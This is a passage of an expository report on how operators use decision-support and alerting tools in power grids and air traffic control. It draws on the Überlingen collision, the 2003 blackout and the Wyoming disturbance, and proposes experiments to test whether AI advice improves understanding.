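4. It finds the cheapest sequence of layouts through the day, where the cost combines line loading with the amount of switching. It repeats this with many random weights to get different plans.
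5. It groups similar plans and selects about 20 to 30 that differ from one another and do well on different goals.
6. It recalculates those plans with the full AC method and shows them to the operator.

The weights matter because often no single plan is best. Suppose one plan needs no switching and has a peak loading of 98 percent, while another needs two switching actions and peaks at 88 percent. With a penalty of 4 percentage points per action, the second plan scores 96 and ranks ahead of the first, but with a penalty of 6 points it scores 100 and ranks behind.

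Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. But a new set of plans every day took too long to calculate and risked overloading the operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. The first deployment therefore gave them a fixed shortlist, which the team planned to revise about once a month.

This was probably a good decision for everyday use, because operators can learn a short list, but the best plan for an unusual day may not be on it. The first version also used optimisation, and its developers mentioned a learned model only as a way to speed it up later. The operators' experience may therefore not carry over to a machine-learning tool whose reasoning is harder to follow.

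Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, and nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often.

Three of the eight then used the tool freely and filled in questionnaires. They rated its usability at 91.7 out of 100 and its workload at zero. Two of the three had been among the best performers in the earlier session, and none was handling an emergency, so these scores are weak evidence of how operators would rate the tool during a busy shift. In the trust questionnaire, all eight operators said they had little familiarity with AI tools. They were neutral about relying on AI and disagreed about how much transparency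 they needed, but were positive about AI's potential to support their work. Their average trust score was 69.2.

The evaluation also compared how the three operators used the tool with the 20 steps its designers expected. The two matched almost perfectly, except that operators sometimes skipped the last two steps, in which they check the exact switching actions, because they already knew those actions. Viebahn and colleagues treat this match as evidence of good design. It does show that the interface is easy to follow. But none of the 20 steps requires the operator to predict what a plan will do or check it against a source outside the tool, so an operator could complete all of them without understanding the plan.

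### When the advice is wrong or missing

A better sign of understanding is what operators do when the advice is wrong. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that their tests did not include cases where GridOptions gave a less than ideal solution, and suggest including such cases in later tests.

Abbas and colleagues could not have detected this kind of good judgement either. They assumed that the adviser's settings were ideal and counted any difference between its suggestion and the person's action as error, so they would have counted it as a mistake if a person had rightly ignored bad advice.

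Taking the tool away would also show whether people learn from the advice or only rely on it. The groups without AI in the formaldehyde experiment don't show this, because they had never used the adviser. An operator who has used it for a year might do well on the first shift without it, having learned to recognise more faults, or badly, having forgotten how to search for them.

### An experiment that could settle it

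A decisive experiment would use experienced operators in a full simulator of their own kind of plant. The formaldehyde study shows that AI advice needs a strong comparison, so one group of crews would have well-prioritised alarms and good on-screen procedures, and another would have the same aids plus AI. Both groups would practise for several weeks, long enough for the AI crews to form habits.

Engineers who had not built the adviser would choose the faults. Some faults would be familiar, while others would combine known faults in a new way or involve a connection missing from the adviser's model, such as a pump that depends on an unexpected power supply. The developers would not see these faults in advance. In Lau and colleagues' trial of ecological displays, the benefit appeared only before the first alarm of an unanticipated event, which suggests that the researchers should also test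 crews at that stage.

At several points, the researchers would pause the simulator, blank every screen and ask each operator the same questions:

- What has failed, and what evidence points to it?
- What else could explain the readings, and how would you check?
- What will the pressure be in five minutes if you do nothing?
- What will it be if you take the action you are planning?

The simulator can calculate the correct forecasts by running ahead from the paused state. People who don't know which crews had AI would score the explanations. The researchers would report these scores separately from recovery time and workload. Some runs would have no pauses, because the questions themselves might make crews think harder.

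Late in the experiment, after many correct recommendations, each crew with AI would receive one that was plausible but wrong. The crews without AI would face the same fault, so that the researchers could measure how often people make that mistake unaided. In a final session, the researchers would switch off the adviser and compare its former users with the crews that had never had it.

The main difficulty is finding enough operators. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 40 to 60 percent, the researchers would need about 95 independent cases with AI and 95 without. Twenty-four crews per group, each facing four new faults, would provide 96 cases, but results from the same crew are related, so the researchers would need more. The estimate of how often crews follow wrong advice would be even less precise. If 30 crews each received one bad recommendation and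 half followed it, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way. Several companies would probably have to pool their crews.

If the crews with AI advice diagnosed new faults better with the screens blank, rejected the bad recommendation and coped when the adviser switched off, they would understand more in the sense that matters. If they were faster on familiar faults but no better at explaining new ones, the adviser would still be useful for routine work, but a control room would need a separate way to diagnose faults the adviser can't recognize.

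## What conflict-prediction tools have done in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers have worked for decades with software that warns of a dangerous interaction, called a conflict, before it happens. In a conflict, two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Over most land routes, they must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Most conflicts do not end in a collision, but preventing them makes it less likely that an ordinary mistake will lead to a disaster.

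### How a conflict probe works

A conflict probe is software that searches for conflicts well before they happen. Paielli and Erzberger (1996), in *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight*, describe three steps:

1. The probe predicts each aircraft's path for the next 20 to 30 minutes from its position, speed and flight plan and the forecast winds.
2. It discards the pairs of aircraft that have almost no chance of meeting.
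3. For each remaining pair, it estimates the probability of a conflict.

The third step depends on how wrong the predicted paths may be. Flight computers hold an aircraft close to its planned track, so the sideways error stays at roughly half a mile to a mile. But pilots usually cruise at a set airspeed, so an error in the wind forecast makes the predicted ground speed wrong. The error along the track therefore grows with each minute of prediction, typically by a quarter of a mile.

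Suppose two airliners are at the same height, each flying 8 miles a minute. One is heading east and the other north, and the northbound aircraft is 10 miles further from the point where their tracks cross. They will be closest when the first is 5 miles past that point and the second is 5 miles short of it. The distance between them will then be

√(5² + 5²) = 7.1 miles

This is about 2 miles more than the minimum, so a probe that ignored uncertainty would report no conflict. Now suppose the sideways error is 1 mile for each aircraft and the two aircraft's errors are independent. For two aircraft crossing at right angles at the same speed, the standard error of the predicted miss distance, t minutes ahead, is

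σ = √(1² + (0.25t)²)

The table below gives the chance that the aircraft will pass within 5 miles of each other, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution. The last column gives the same chance for two aircraft that the probe predicts will collide.

| Minutes ahead | Standard error (miles) | Chance of conflict if predicted to miss by 7.1 miles | Chance of conflict if predicted to collide |
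|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 7% | over 99% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 22% | 94% |
| 20 | 5.1 | 33% | 67% |

If the probe issues an alert whenever the chance of a conflict exceeds 30 percent, it will issue one for the first pair at 20 minutes, and two out of three such alerts will be false. A 50 percent threshold would prevent those alerts, but it would also miss the one such pair in three that does end in a conflict, at least until a later update. Even for aircraft on a predicted collision course, a third of the alerts at 20 minutes would be false. Waiting makes the prediction more certain, but the aircraft may then have to turn more sharply.

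Real traffic is harder to predict because aircraft turn, climb and descend. In *Performance Analysis of a Conflict Probe Utilizing Only State Vector Information*, Bilimoria, Paglione and Lee tested a simple probe that assumed each aircraft would continue in a straight line. They used recordings of more than 2,500 flights over almost eight hours from the Indianapolis control centre. Controllers had prevented nearly all the conflicts, so the researchers shifted the flights in time to create 546 new ones.

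The rates of false and missed alerts both rose steeply as look-ahead time increased to five minutes, then climbed slowly towards 100 percent. More than half of the conflicts and near-conflicts involved a change of route or height shortly beforehand, so using flight plans would have prevented many of the errors at short look-ahead times. It would have helped less at longer ones, where small errors in measured speed and direction had time to grow.

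A conflict probe can compensate for a missed detection by checking again as the aircraft approach. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, studied drones with imperfect navigation. A single check had less than a 50% chance of detecting a conflict at the limit of the look-ahead time, but repeated checks gave the software more chances to detect it.

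### Probes, short-term alerts and TCAS

Controllers and pilots have three kinds of warning, each for a different amount of remaining time:

| Tool | Typical warning time | Who receives it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-term conflict probe | Up to 20 or 30 minutes | Controllers | A possible conflict, with time to plan |
| Short-term conflict alert | About two minutes | Controllers | An alarm that calls for prompt action |
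| TCAS | Less than a minute | Pilots | A warning, then an order to climb or descend |

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, needs no ground equipment. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates every second when each will be closest to its own. At cruising altitude, it warns the pilots about 48 seconds before that moment and gives them an instruction about 35 seconds before it. The two aircraft's computers coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS goes further than an awareness tool because it tells pilots what to do, though they still fly the manoeuvre.

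The Indianapolis replay measured how reliable alerts were, but not safety or workload. A probe could give many false alerts and still prevent accidents, or give accurate alerts that controllers did not need. Long-term accident rates can't isolate the effect of these tools, because radar, training and procedures also improved over the same decades.

### The Überlingen collision of 2002

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, gives the times in UTC, two hours behind local time.

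Two controllers in Zurich were on duty for that airspace, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were reorganising the sectors that night. They put the radar screens into a fallback mode, which removed the visual short-term conflict alert, and switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The remaining controller knew that the fallback mode raised the minimum separation from 5 miles to 7, but did not know all the functions it removed.

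Shortly after 21:30, both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing tracks, about 64 miles apart. An ordinary instruction would have separated them. But a delayed Airbus was approaching the nearby airport at Friedrichshafen, and the controller had to guide it from the next desk on a different radio frequency. The backup telephone was faulty too, and the controller failed seven times to reach Friedrichshafen.

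To keep the required separation, the controller had to tell the Tupolev to descend by 21:33:49. BFU estimates that the visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, which would have left roughly 45 seconds to give that instruction. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, did receive an alert on their own system at 21:33:24. They tried 11 times to telephone Zurich but could not get through. The last minute went as follows:

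| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews about nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev starts down |
| 21:35:00 | Zurich's computer sounds an audible alert, but nobody in the control room hears it |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
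| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was issuing a climb instruction. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller told the crew the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. After seeing the Tupolev begin to descend, the controller considered the problem solved and went back to handling the Airbus.

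The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the TCAS orders would also have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. This supports the sceptics' claim that a safety device can create a new interaction. It gives less support to doing without the device, because the controller had already acted too late to keep the required separation.

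Nobody had a display that showed both the TCAS instructions and the controller's. TCAS could have sent its instructions to the ground automatically, but that function was not yet in use. The Zurich radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so it would not have clearly shown the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision. The Tupolev's crew knew that its own instructions conflicted, but no instrument showed which instruction the Boeing had received. The Boeing's crew could hear the controller talking to the Tupolev, but its copilot was away from the controls when the controller gave the first instruction.

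### A rule for contradictory instructions

The documents available to the Tupolev's crew were contradictory. The aircraft's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS instruction, but also described air traffic control as the main way to avoid collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to controllers. The BFU argued that TCAS could work only if crews always followed its instructions immediately and then told the controller.

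The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, later made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. ICAO's procedures had already barred controllers from redirecting an aircraft once its crew reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but that protection failed at Überlingen because the controller did not hear the report.

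The new rule lets pilots act safely without understanding the whole situation, which is sensible when they have half a minute left. It works because TCAS gives each aircraft a simple, coordinated response. A grid operator facing an unfamiliar fault rarely has an equivalent.

Before the Überlingen accident, engineers had developed a change to TCAS that made it better at reversing its instructions when one crew did not comply. Eurocontrol's simulations indicated that the changed version would have reversed the instructions at Überlingen and separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed its new instruction.

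### Advice in the controller's own style

Conflict probes mostly leave the solution to the controller. The European research project MAHALO also used machine learning to suggest solutions, and studied whether people work better with advice that resembles their own decisions or with advice that comes with a good explanation. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes trials with 35 working controllers in two countries.

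The researchers first recorded how each controller resolved conflicts and used those decisions to train the system. In the main trials, the advice was based on a model of that controller's style, a model of the group's average style, or an optimised solution. They also tested three kinds of explanation. The simplest showed the aircraft's movements as lines on the screen, the second added a more detailed diagram, and the third added text to the diagram.

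*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* sorts AI advice into four types. Advice that seems strange is "stupid" if the controller can't understand it and "peculiar" if the controller can. Advice that seems right is "confusing" without an explanation and "perfect" with one. These labels describe the controller's impression, so even "perfect" advice can be wrong. If a controller often overlooks climbing aircraft, a system trained on that controller's decisions may miss them too, in which case their agreement on a plan is poor evidence that it is safe.

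CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that the controllers were open to using the system, but less enthusiastic about accepting every solution or acting on its output without inspecting it first. That caution is encouraging, because a controller who inspects the advice may catch an error. However, the finding is about attitudes and doesn't show how many wrong suggestions the controllers would have rejected.

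### AI agents in training in Britain

Project Bluebird is more ambitious, because it develops AI agents that could direct aircraft themselves. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic service. The project is still useful for judging awareness tools, because it tests AI against the standards that human controllers must meet.

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a digital twin of the en route airspace that London's area control centre manages. The paper reports that the twin can run up to 200 times faster than real time, fast enough to simulate an eight-hour shift in less than two and a half minutes. Qualified controllers can watch an agent work in the twin and judge the agent's competence.

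*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that the assessment adapts NATS's basic course for trainees. The team wants human assessors because good controlling is hard to express in numbers. For example, an agent might keep every pair of aircraft 5 miles apart but order so many late turns that no supervisor would trust it. The course covers only the fundamentals, so a pass would not show that an agent was ready for live traffic. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), the project also plans a shadow trial, in which the AI receives live data from a real sector but does not control the aircraft.

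### SMART in the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has moved faster with a planning tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). It began using SMART around Washington, D.C., on September 21, 2026, and announced on November 10 that it was expanding the tool to all 22 en route control centres.

Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reports that SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion. FAA specialists review the results and send scheduling recommendations through the national command centre to local managers, who decide whether to use them. Graham (2026), in *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management*, quotes the FAA's claim that SMART can "identify potential conflicts before they occur". But its recommendations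 concern the flow of traffic, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights in its first weeks, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day over about 50 days. The figures suggest that the tool can find more efficient routes, but they don't measure whether controllers had fewer conflicts to resolve or understood the traffic better.

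More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA in October to suspend the first deployment until the agency answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. If the evaluation began with the Washington launch, it had 40 days left when the FAA announced the national expansion. Ryan reports that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

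### Why airspace is easier to predict than a power grid

Simple prediction tools work in air traffic control partly because the problem is relatively simple. Controllers divide airspace into sectors, and most conflicts involve two aircraft. A sector with 20 aircraft has only 190 pairs, so software can check them all. The dangerous condition is also easy to define as a distance between aircraft.

Aircraft at a safe distance barely affect one another's movement, so when a controller turns one, the others continue as before, although the turn may create a conflict with a third aircraft. But when a power grid loses a line, power shifts across many other lines at once. The success of conflict probes is therefore good evidence for tools that watch a known limit, such as the loading of a particular line, but much weaker evidence for tools meant to find an unknown connection.

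In the Überlingen collision, predicting that the aircraft would meet was easy, and the computers in Karlsruhe did it. But the unexpected interactions involved the radar maintenance, the telephones, the staffing and the two sources of instructions, none of which a conflict probe models.

Sectors also share equipment. *FAA Ground Stop* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that a telecommunications failure on November 13, 2026 made US communications and radar unstable, and the FAA halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. The problem began while a contractor was replacing old copper lines with fibre. In 2023, a fault in the UK's flight-planning system also caused disruption far beyond any one sector. Dividing up the airspace limits how many aircraft each controller must follow, but it does not contain a failure in shared equipment.

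### A live trial in working sectors

AI would extend what existing probes do if it gave useful warnings about groups of aircraft or traffic crossing several sectors, especially during storms. Researchers could start with a shadow trial, keeping the tool's warnings hidden from controllers. They would face the same problem as Bilimoria and colleagues, because controllers prevent most conflicts. If a controller turned an aircraft after the tool had predicted a conflict, the researchers would have to simulate the flight without that turn before calling the warning false.

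They could then give controllers the tool on randomly chosen shifts and the existing probe on the others. Losses of separation would probably be too rare to compare, but the trial could compare the number of short-term conflict alerts, which warn of a predicted loss up to about two minutes ahead. Suppose a sector normally has 20 alerts per 1,000 hours of operation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 15, the trial would need about 11,000 sector-hours with the tool and 11,000 without. Twenty sectors, each open for 12 hours a day, could provide those in about three months.

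Controllers could also reduce the number of alerts by leaving unnecessarily large gaps between aircraft, so the researchers would have to measure delays and workload. To check understanding, they could occasionally have a colleague take over the traffic, then hide the tool and ask the controller to predict the effects of a proposed turn. They should report results for groups of three or more aircraft separately, because ordinary pairs could otherwise dominate the average.

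The trial should include nights when technicians have switched off part of the system, as long as a second controller stays at the desk. Those shifts would show whether controllers can tell from the tool which of its functions are missing. The Zurich controller did not fully know which functions were missing.

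## What happens when the tool fails and nobody notices?

On August 14, 2003, the alarm software used by grid operators in Ohio stopped working. Unlike the controller in the Überlingen accident, who knew that the radar was in a fallback mode, the operators did not know about the failure. They took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid had no problems. The blackout that followed cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, some for four days.

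FirstEnergy, which ran the lines around Cleveland and Akron, and MISO, the regional reliability coordinator, should both have seen it coming. MISO watched a wider area and was supposed to warn FirstEnergy of trouble. Each organisation lost an awareness tool that afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

### The coordinator's estimator

MISO's state estimator normally ran every five minutes and supplied data for MISO's contingency analysis. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, it produced a result with an unacceptably large error at about 12:15. A 230-kilovolt line was out of service, but nobody had yet linked its status to the estimator, which still treated the line as working. An analyst corrected the status and had a good estimate by 13:00, but had switched off the automatic run while investigating and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

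Staff discovered this at about 14:40 and restarted the automatic run, but the estimator would not solve. At 14:02 another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had touched a tree in southern Ohio and tripped. It was in another coordinator's area, PJM's, and nobody had linked its status either. By 15:09 an engineer suspected this line, but MISO's operator mistakenly said it was in service, so the engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to get a solution with the line marked as in service. The operator phoned PJM at about 15:29 and learned that it was out.

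MISO had working contingency results again at 15:41 and fully automatic tools at 16:04. The uncontrollable part of the cascade began two minutes later.

### FirstEnergy's silent alarms

Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up. The rest of the control software kept collecting correct measurements. Operators could have found a failed line by checking their screens one at a time, but they had no reason to do so.

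At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed. The system automatically moved its software, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading. The Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed.

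Each server failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who did not tell the control room. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running. They concluded that they had fixed it without asking the operators whether the alarms worked, but the alarm program was still frozen.

Meanwhile, people outside the control room kept phoning. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, asked about a line that had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. No operator told the computer staff that the alarms were not working until 15:42, about an hour and a half after the last alarm had arrived. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* notes that on a typical day scores of routine alarms would have come in over that period. Their absence was a sign of the failure, but FirstEnergy had no software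 that checked for it.

### What each side can claim from 2003

Investigators later built a model of the eastern grid with more than 43,000 buses and matched it to measurements from over 1,500 places. At 15:05, just before FirstEnergy's first major line failed, the modelled grid could survive any one of the more than 800 single losses they tested. After that line failed, either of two of those losses would have pushed other lines beyond their emergency ratings, so the grid was no longer N-1 secure.

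This is good evidence for the optimists, because there was still time to act. MISO also had a simpler monitoring tool, but it took its list of failed lines from a data exchange that some companies updated only once a day. NERC finds that with current data, the tool would have shown by 15:10 that losing the Hanna–Juniper line would overload another line. Hanna–Juniper failed at 15:32. MISO phoned FirstEnergy with that warning at 15:36, unaware that the line had already failed.

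So working tools could have given FirstEnergy about 22 minutes to prepare, though it is less certain that the company would have used the time. By about 15:46, the only remedy left was to cut off customers using at least 1,500 megawatts, roughly an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand, and even that may have been too late. The Task Force judged the operators poorly trained for emergencies, and it could find no plan for losing the area's most important power station.

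The tools also could not have predicted the first line failure. The three major lines failed at 44, 88 and 93 percent of their emergency ratings, because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them, and a line at 44 percent counts as comfortably safe in contingency analysis. Once the first line had failed, the analysis could have shown what that meant for the rest of the grid.

Sceptics can point to the loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line, which had no significant effect on flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area in the investigators' simulations. It mattered to Cleveland only because MISO's estimator could not solve without knowing the line's status. The tool thus created an unplanned interaction of the kind Perrow described. Still, when the estimator failed, MISO had roughly the information it would have had without one, so this is evidence that such tools are fragile, not that MISO would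 have been better off without them.

The alarm failure at FirstEnergy supports the sceptics more strongly. Operators rejected correct reports from neighbours, including AEP, because of what their out-of-date screens showed. A control room that had never had alarms would probably have listened to AEP. Design researchers would add that the screens looked the same whether the grid was healthy or the software had failed, a fault that designers can fix.

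### A backup that stops on the same input

FirstEnergy's backup server failed because it inherited the stalled program. A backup also failed at the British air traffic service NATS on August 28, 2023. NATS's flight-planning software received a valid plan whose route included two different waypoints with the same code, thousands of miles apart. When the software tried to work out where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, it chose the wrong waypoint and got an impossible route. NATS had designed it to stop in such a case rather than pass unreliable data to controllers. The backup took over, read the same plan and stopped too, so both were down within 20 seconds.

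The independent review for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled. Controllers still had radar, radio and about four hours of stored flight plans. Once those ran out, staff would have to enter plans by hand, so NATS restricted traffic. The review also found that an engineer needed about an hour and a half to reach the site, and that more than four hours passed before NATS asked the software's manufacturer for help.

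A second copy of a program can take over when a computer breaks, but it will mishandle the same inputs as the first. However, NATS knew at once that it had lost the system, unlike FirstEnergy, and controllers did not receive a false route. But one odd flight plan stopped the processing of all the others. Setting that plan aside for a person to check would have disrupted the schedule less without making the aircraft less safe.

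### How often control rooms lose their tools

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* counts 42 significant failures of control-room software across North America in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the trend since 2020 is downward. Ten of them involved the loss of state estimation or contingency analysis, up from six in 2023. None of the 42 caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customers' supply.

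These counts leave out short failures. ERCOT's *Operating Procedure Manual* (2026) requires a report when a loss of monitoring or control hampers operators' decisions for at least 30 continuous minutes. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* lists five such events in Texas in 2025, down from eight, lasting about 79 minutes on average. ERCOT's state estimator reached a solution more than 99.98 percent of the time. If it ran every five minutes, no more than about 21 runs a year would have failed.

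Modelling of neighbouring systems was the main contributor to the loss of estimators and contingency analyses in 2024. Companies have extended their models to see trouble coming from outside, but a bigger model takes in more data that may be wrong. MISO had this problem in 2003 with the Stuart–Atlanta line.

Losing a tool is a bigger risk than these figures make it look, because tool failures and grid failures are often linked. A control room that lost its tools for 79 minutes once a year would be without them 0.015 percent of the time. If the failures were independent, an emergency would rarely fall in that gap. But MISO's estimator stopped solving because a line had tripped. In an emergency many lines trip at once, so that is when an estimator's model of the network is most likely to be wrong.

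The figures also mostly describe tools that someone knew had failed. They may leave out programs that keep running but give wrong answers.

### Wyoming, 2025

On November 13, 2025, about 250,000 customers in and around Wyoming lost power, some for more than nine hours. WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026) traces the blackout to a planned switching operation that three control rooms had studied beforehand. (WECC oversees the reliability of the western grid.)

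The utility PacifiCorp wanted to take a 500-kilovolt line out of service at its Aeolus substation. A protection scheme normally shut down wind turbines if that line was lost. PacifiCorp followed its usual practice and raised the scheme's trigger level so it would not act during the switching. It then ran its contingency analysis several times and saw no problems. An operator opened the line at 12:43. The voltage at Aeolus fell to 28 percent of normal in about a third of a second, and within six seconds the surrounding network had broken away and collapsed.

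PacifiCorp's software had calculated that the voltage would fall to 450 kilovolts, which should have triggered an alarm. But nobody had switched on the low-voltage alarms for that part of the network when it entered service in 2020. The 450-kilovolt estimate was also too high, because 43 percent of the generators in the model had no working limit on the reactive power they could supply. They produced whatever was needed to hold the voltage up and let the calculation finish.

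The coordinator, RC West, got a better result from its contingency analysis, which showed dangerously low voltages. Its last scan before the blackout could not solve for the loss of the line that PacifiCorp was about to open, a failure that often indicates a voltage collapse. But about 64 contingencies in the area had failed to solve in the previous two months, and offline studies had found no danger. The staff doubted the warning and asked an engineer to check it. They also phoned PacifiCorp at 12:20, but the two sides understood the call differently, disagreeing on when the line would open and whether PacifiCorp would first reduce its wind output.

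RC West did not know that PacifiCorp had raised the trigger level, because the only sign it had was a small box on one display that changed from solid to empty. A second coordinator, SPP, assumed the protection scheme would act, and its study also showed no problem. Anyone who had followed the majority of the three tools would have opened the line.

The doubts at RC West were understandable, but they were a weak reason to let the work go ahead. Even if the 64 cases were independent and all harmless, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about one in 20 such warnings was real. A one-in-20 chance of a regional blackout is a good reason to delay maintenance for an hour. Conditions that day were also unusual, with eight other lines in the area already out of service and wind output much higher than the day-ahead studies had assumed.

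### How to reveal a silent failure

A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends every few seconds to show that it is still running. A separate program warns the operators if the signal stops. This takes little work to set up and catches crashes, but it can miss a program that is running without doing its job. FirstEnergy's restarted server would have passed this check, since its diagnostics showed all the expected processes running.

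A better version would test the whole chain by creating a clearly labelled test alarm once a minute and checking that it reaches the operators' screens. At FirstEnergy, this would have revealed the fault by about 14:16, about 50 minutes before the first major line failed. The label matters because NORAD's false warning in 1980 began as a test message in the same format as a real one.

Heartbeats can also cause problems. When a backup server stops receiving them from the main server, it cannot determine whether that server or only the link between them has failed. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) summarises a case in which a failed connection left two servers acting as the main one, with mismatched databases, and the control system needed a complete restart. A third computer that selects the main server can prevent this.

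In another case PJM describes, the secure connection between two control centres stayed active while the data it should have carried was blocked, so a heartbeat from the connection would have looked normal. Showing the age of each measurement solves this problem, provided that the age is counted from when the meter took the reading. If the receiving computer adds the timestamp instead, an old value can look new every time the computer copies it. A calculated result should also show the age of the oldest measurement that affects it.

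The Wyoming blackout shows why this is useful after a failure as well as before. RC West's data from SPP froze at 12:20, 23 minutes before the collapse, and stayed frozen for 64 minutes. Its staff could not see how far the blackout extended and decided they did not need their restoration plan.

Neither method catches an up-to-date measurement that the operator misinterprets. Black Hills Energy's display showed a line as in service if the switches at its ends were closed. When the company lost its whole northern network in the blackout, the switches were closed, so the display showed dead lines as in service. Its operators did not notice at first when PacifiCorp later sent power back into that network without warning. WECC and NERC advise companies to determine a line's status from two sources, such as the switch position and the voltage. They also suggest checking the results of live tools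 against separate offline ones, which helps only if the offline tool does not use the same faulty model.

### Is a tool that always answers harder to catch?

A learned estimator such as GENCO always returns an estimate, so operators lose the warning that a failed run would give them. By default, this probably makes its errors harder to notice. PacifiCorp's contingency analysis had a similar problem, although it used no machine learning as far as the investigators describe it. It modeled generators without realistic limits, so it found a solution where RC West's tool found none, and that solution reassured everyone who relied on it.

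But a failure to solve is a crude warning. MISO's staff could tell from it only that something was wrong somewhere in a region covering several states, and they needed 49 minutes to find out what. Stuart–Atlanta hardly affected northern Ohio, so a more tolerant estimator might have shown the danger around Cleveland even if it was somewhat wrong about the south of the state. In Wyoming the warning was correct, but people had learned to doubt it after repeated false ones.

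Developers can also have a learned tool check its estimate against the meter readings, as conventional estimators do, and warn staff when the two differ too much. Large residuals around one substation would show staff where to look, which a failed run often does not. The check would miss errors that agree with one another, whether by accident or by an attacker's design. The alarm threshold would also have to be high enough to avoid another 64 false warnings.

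A failure-injection test, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system to see who notices, could measure the difference. Working on a copy of the control room fed with recorded data, they would give some crews a conventional estimator, some a learned one, and some a learned one with the residual check. Without telling the crews when, they would introduce faults like these:

- a line that has tripped but still appears as in service
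- a data feed that freezes while its connection stays active
- an alarm program that stalls and then moves to the backup server
- generators without limits on their reactive power
- a new line that is missing from the model

The engineers should introduce some faults during a simulated storm, because tools and grids tend to fail together. They should also include runs with no fault, to count false alarms. For each fault, they would record how long the crew took to notice it, how wrong the picture of the most heavily loaded lines became before then, and whether anyone acted on that picture. If 80 percent of crews noticed a fault within ten minutes with one tool and 50 percent with another, about 40 runs with each tool would usually be enough to detect the difference.

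If crews using the plain learned estimator worked from a wrong picture of the situation for longer, the sceptics would be right about that design. If the residual check eliminated the difference, the problem would be the missing warning rather than machine learning itself.

Much smaller tests are worth running after every change to the software. PacifiCorp's low-voltage alarms had been off for five years. Simulating one low voltage in 2020 and checking whether the alarm appeared would have exposed the mistake.

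## Can attackers control what operators see?

FirstEnergy's operators lost their alarms by accident in 2003. An attacker can cause the same loss deliberately, time it to do the most harm, and disable the backups too.

Attackers can blind operators by taking away their view of the system, or deceive them by giving them a false one. Blinding is easier because the attacker only has to break something, but operators who know they are blind can send someone to look at the equipment. Deceived operators have no reason to do that, but the false readings must look right for as long as the attack lasts, which takes much more knowledge of the plant.

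### Stuxnet

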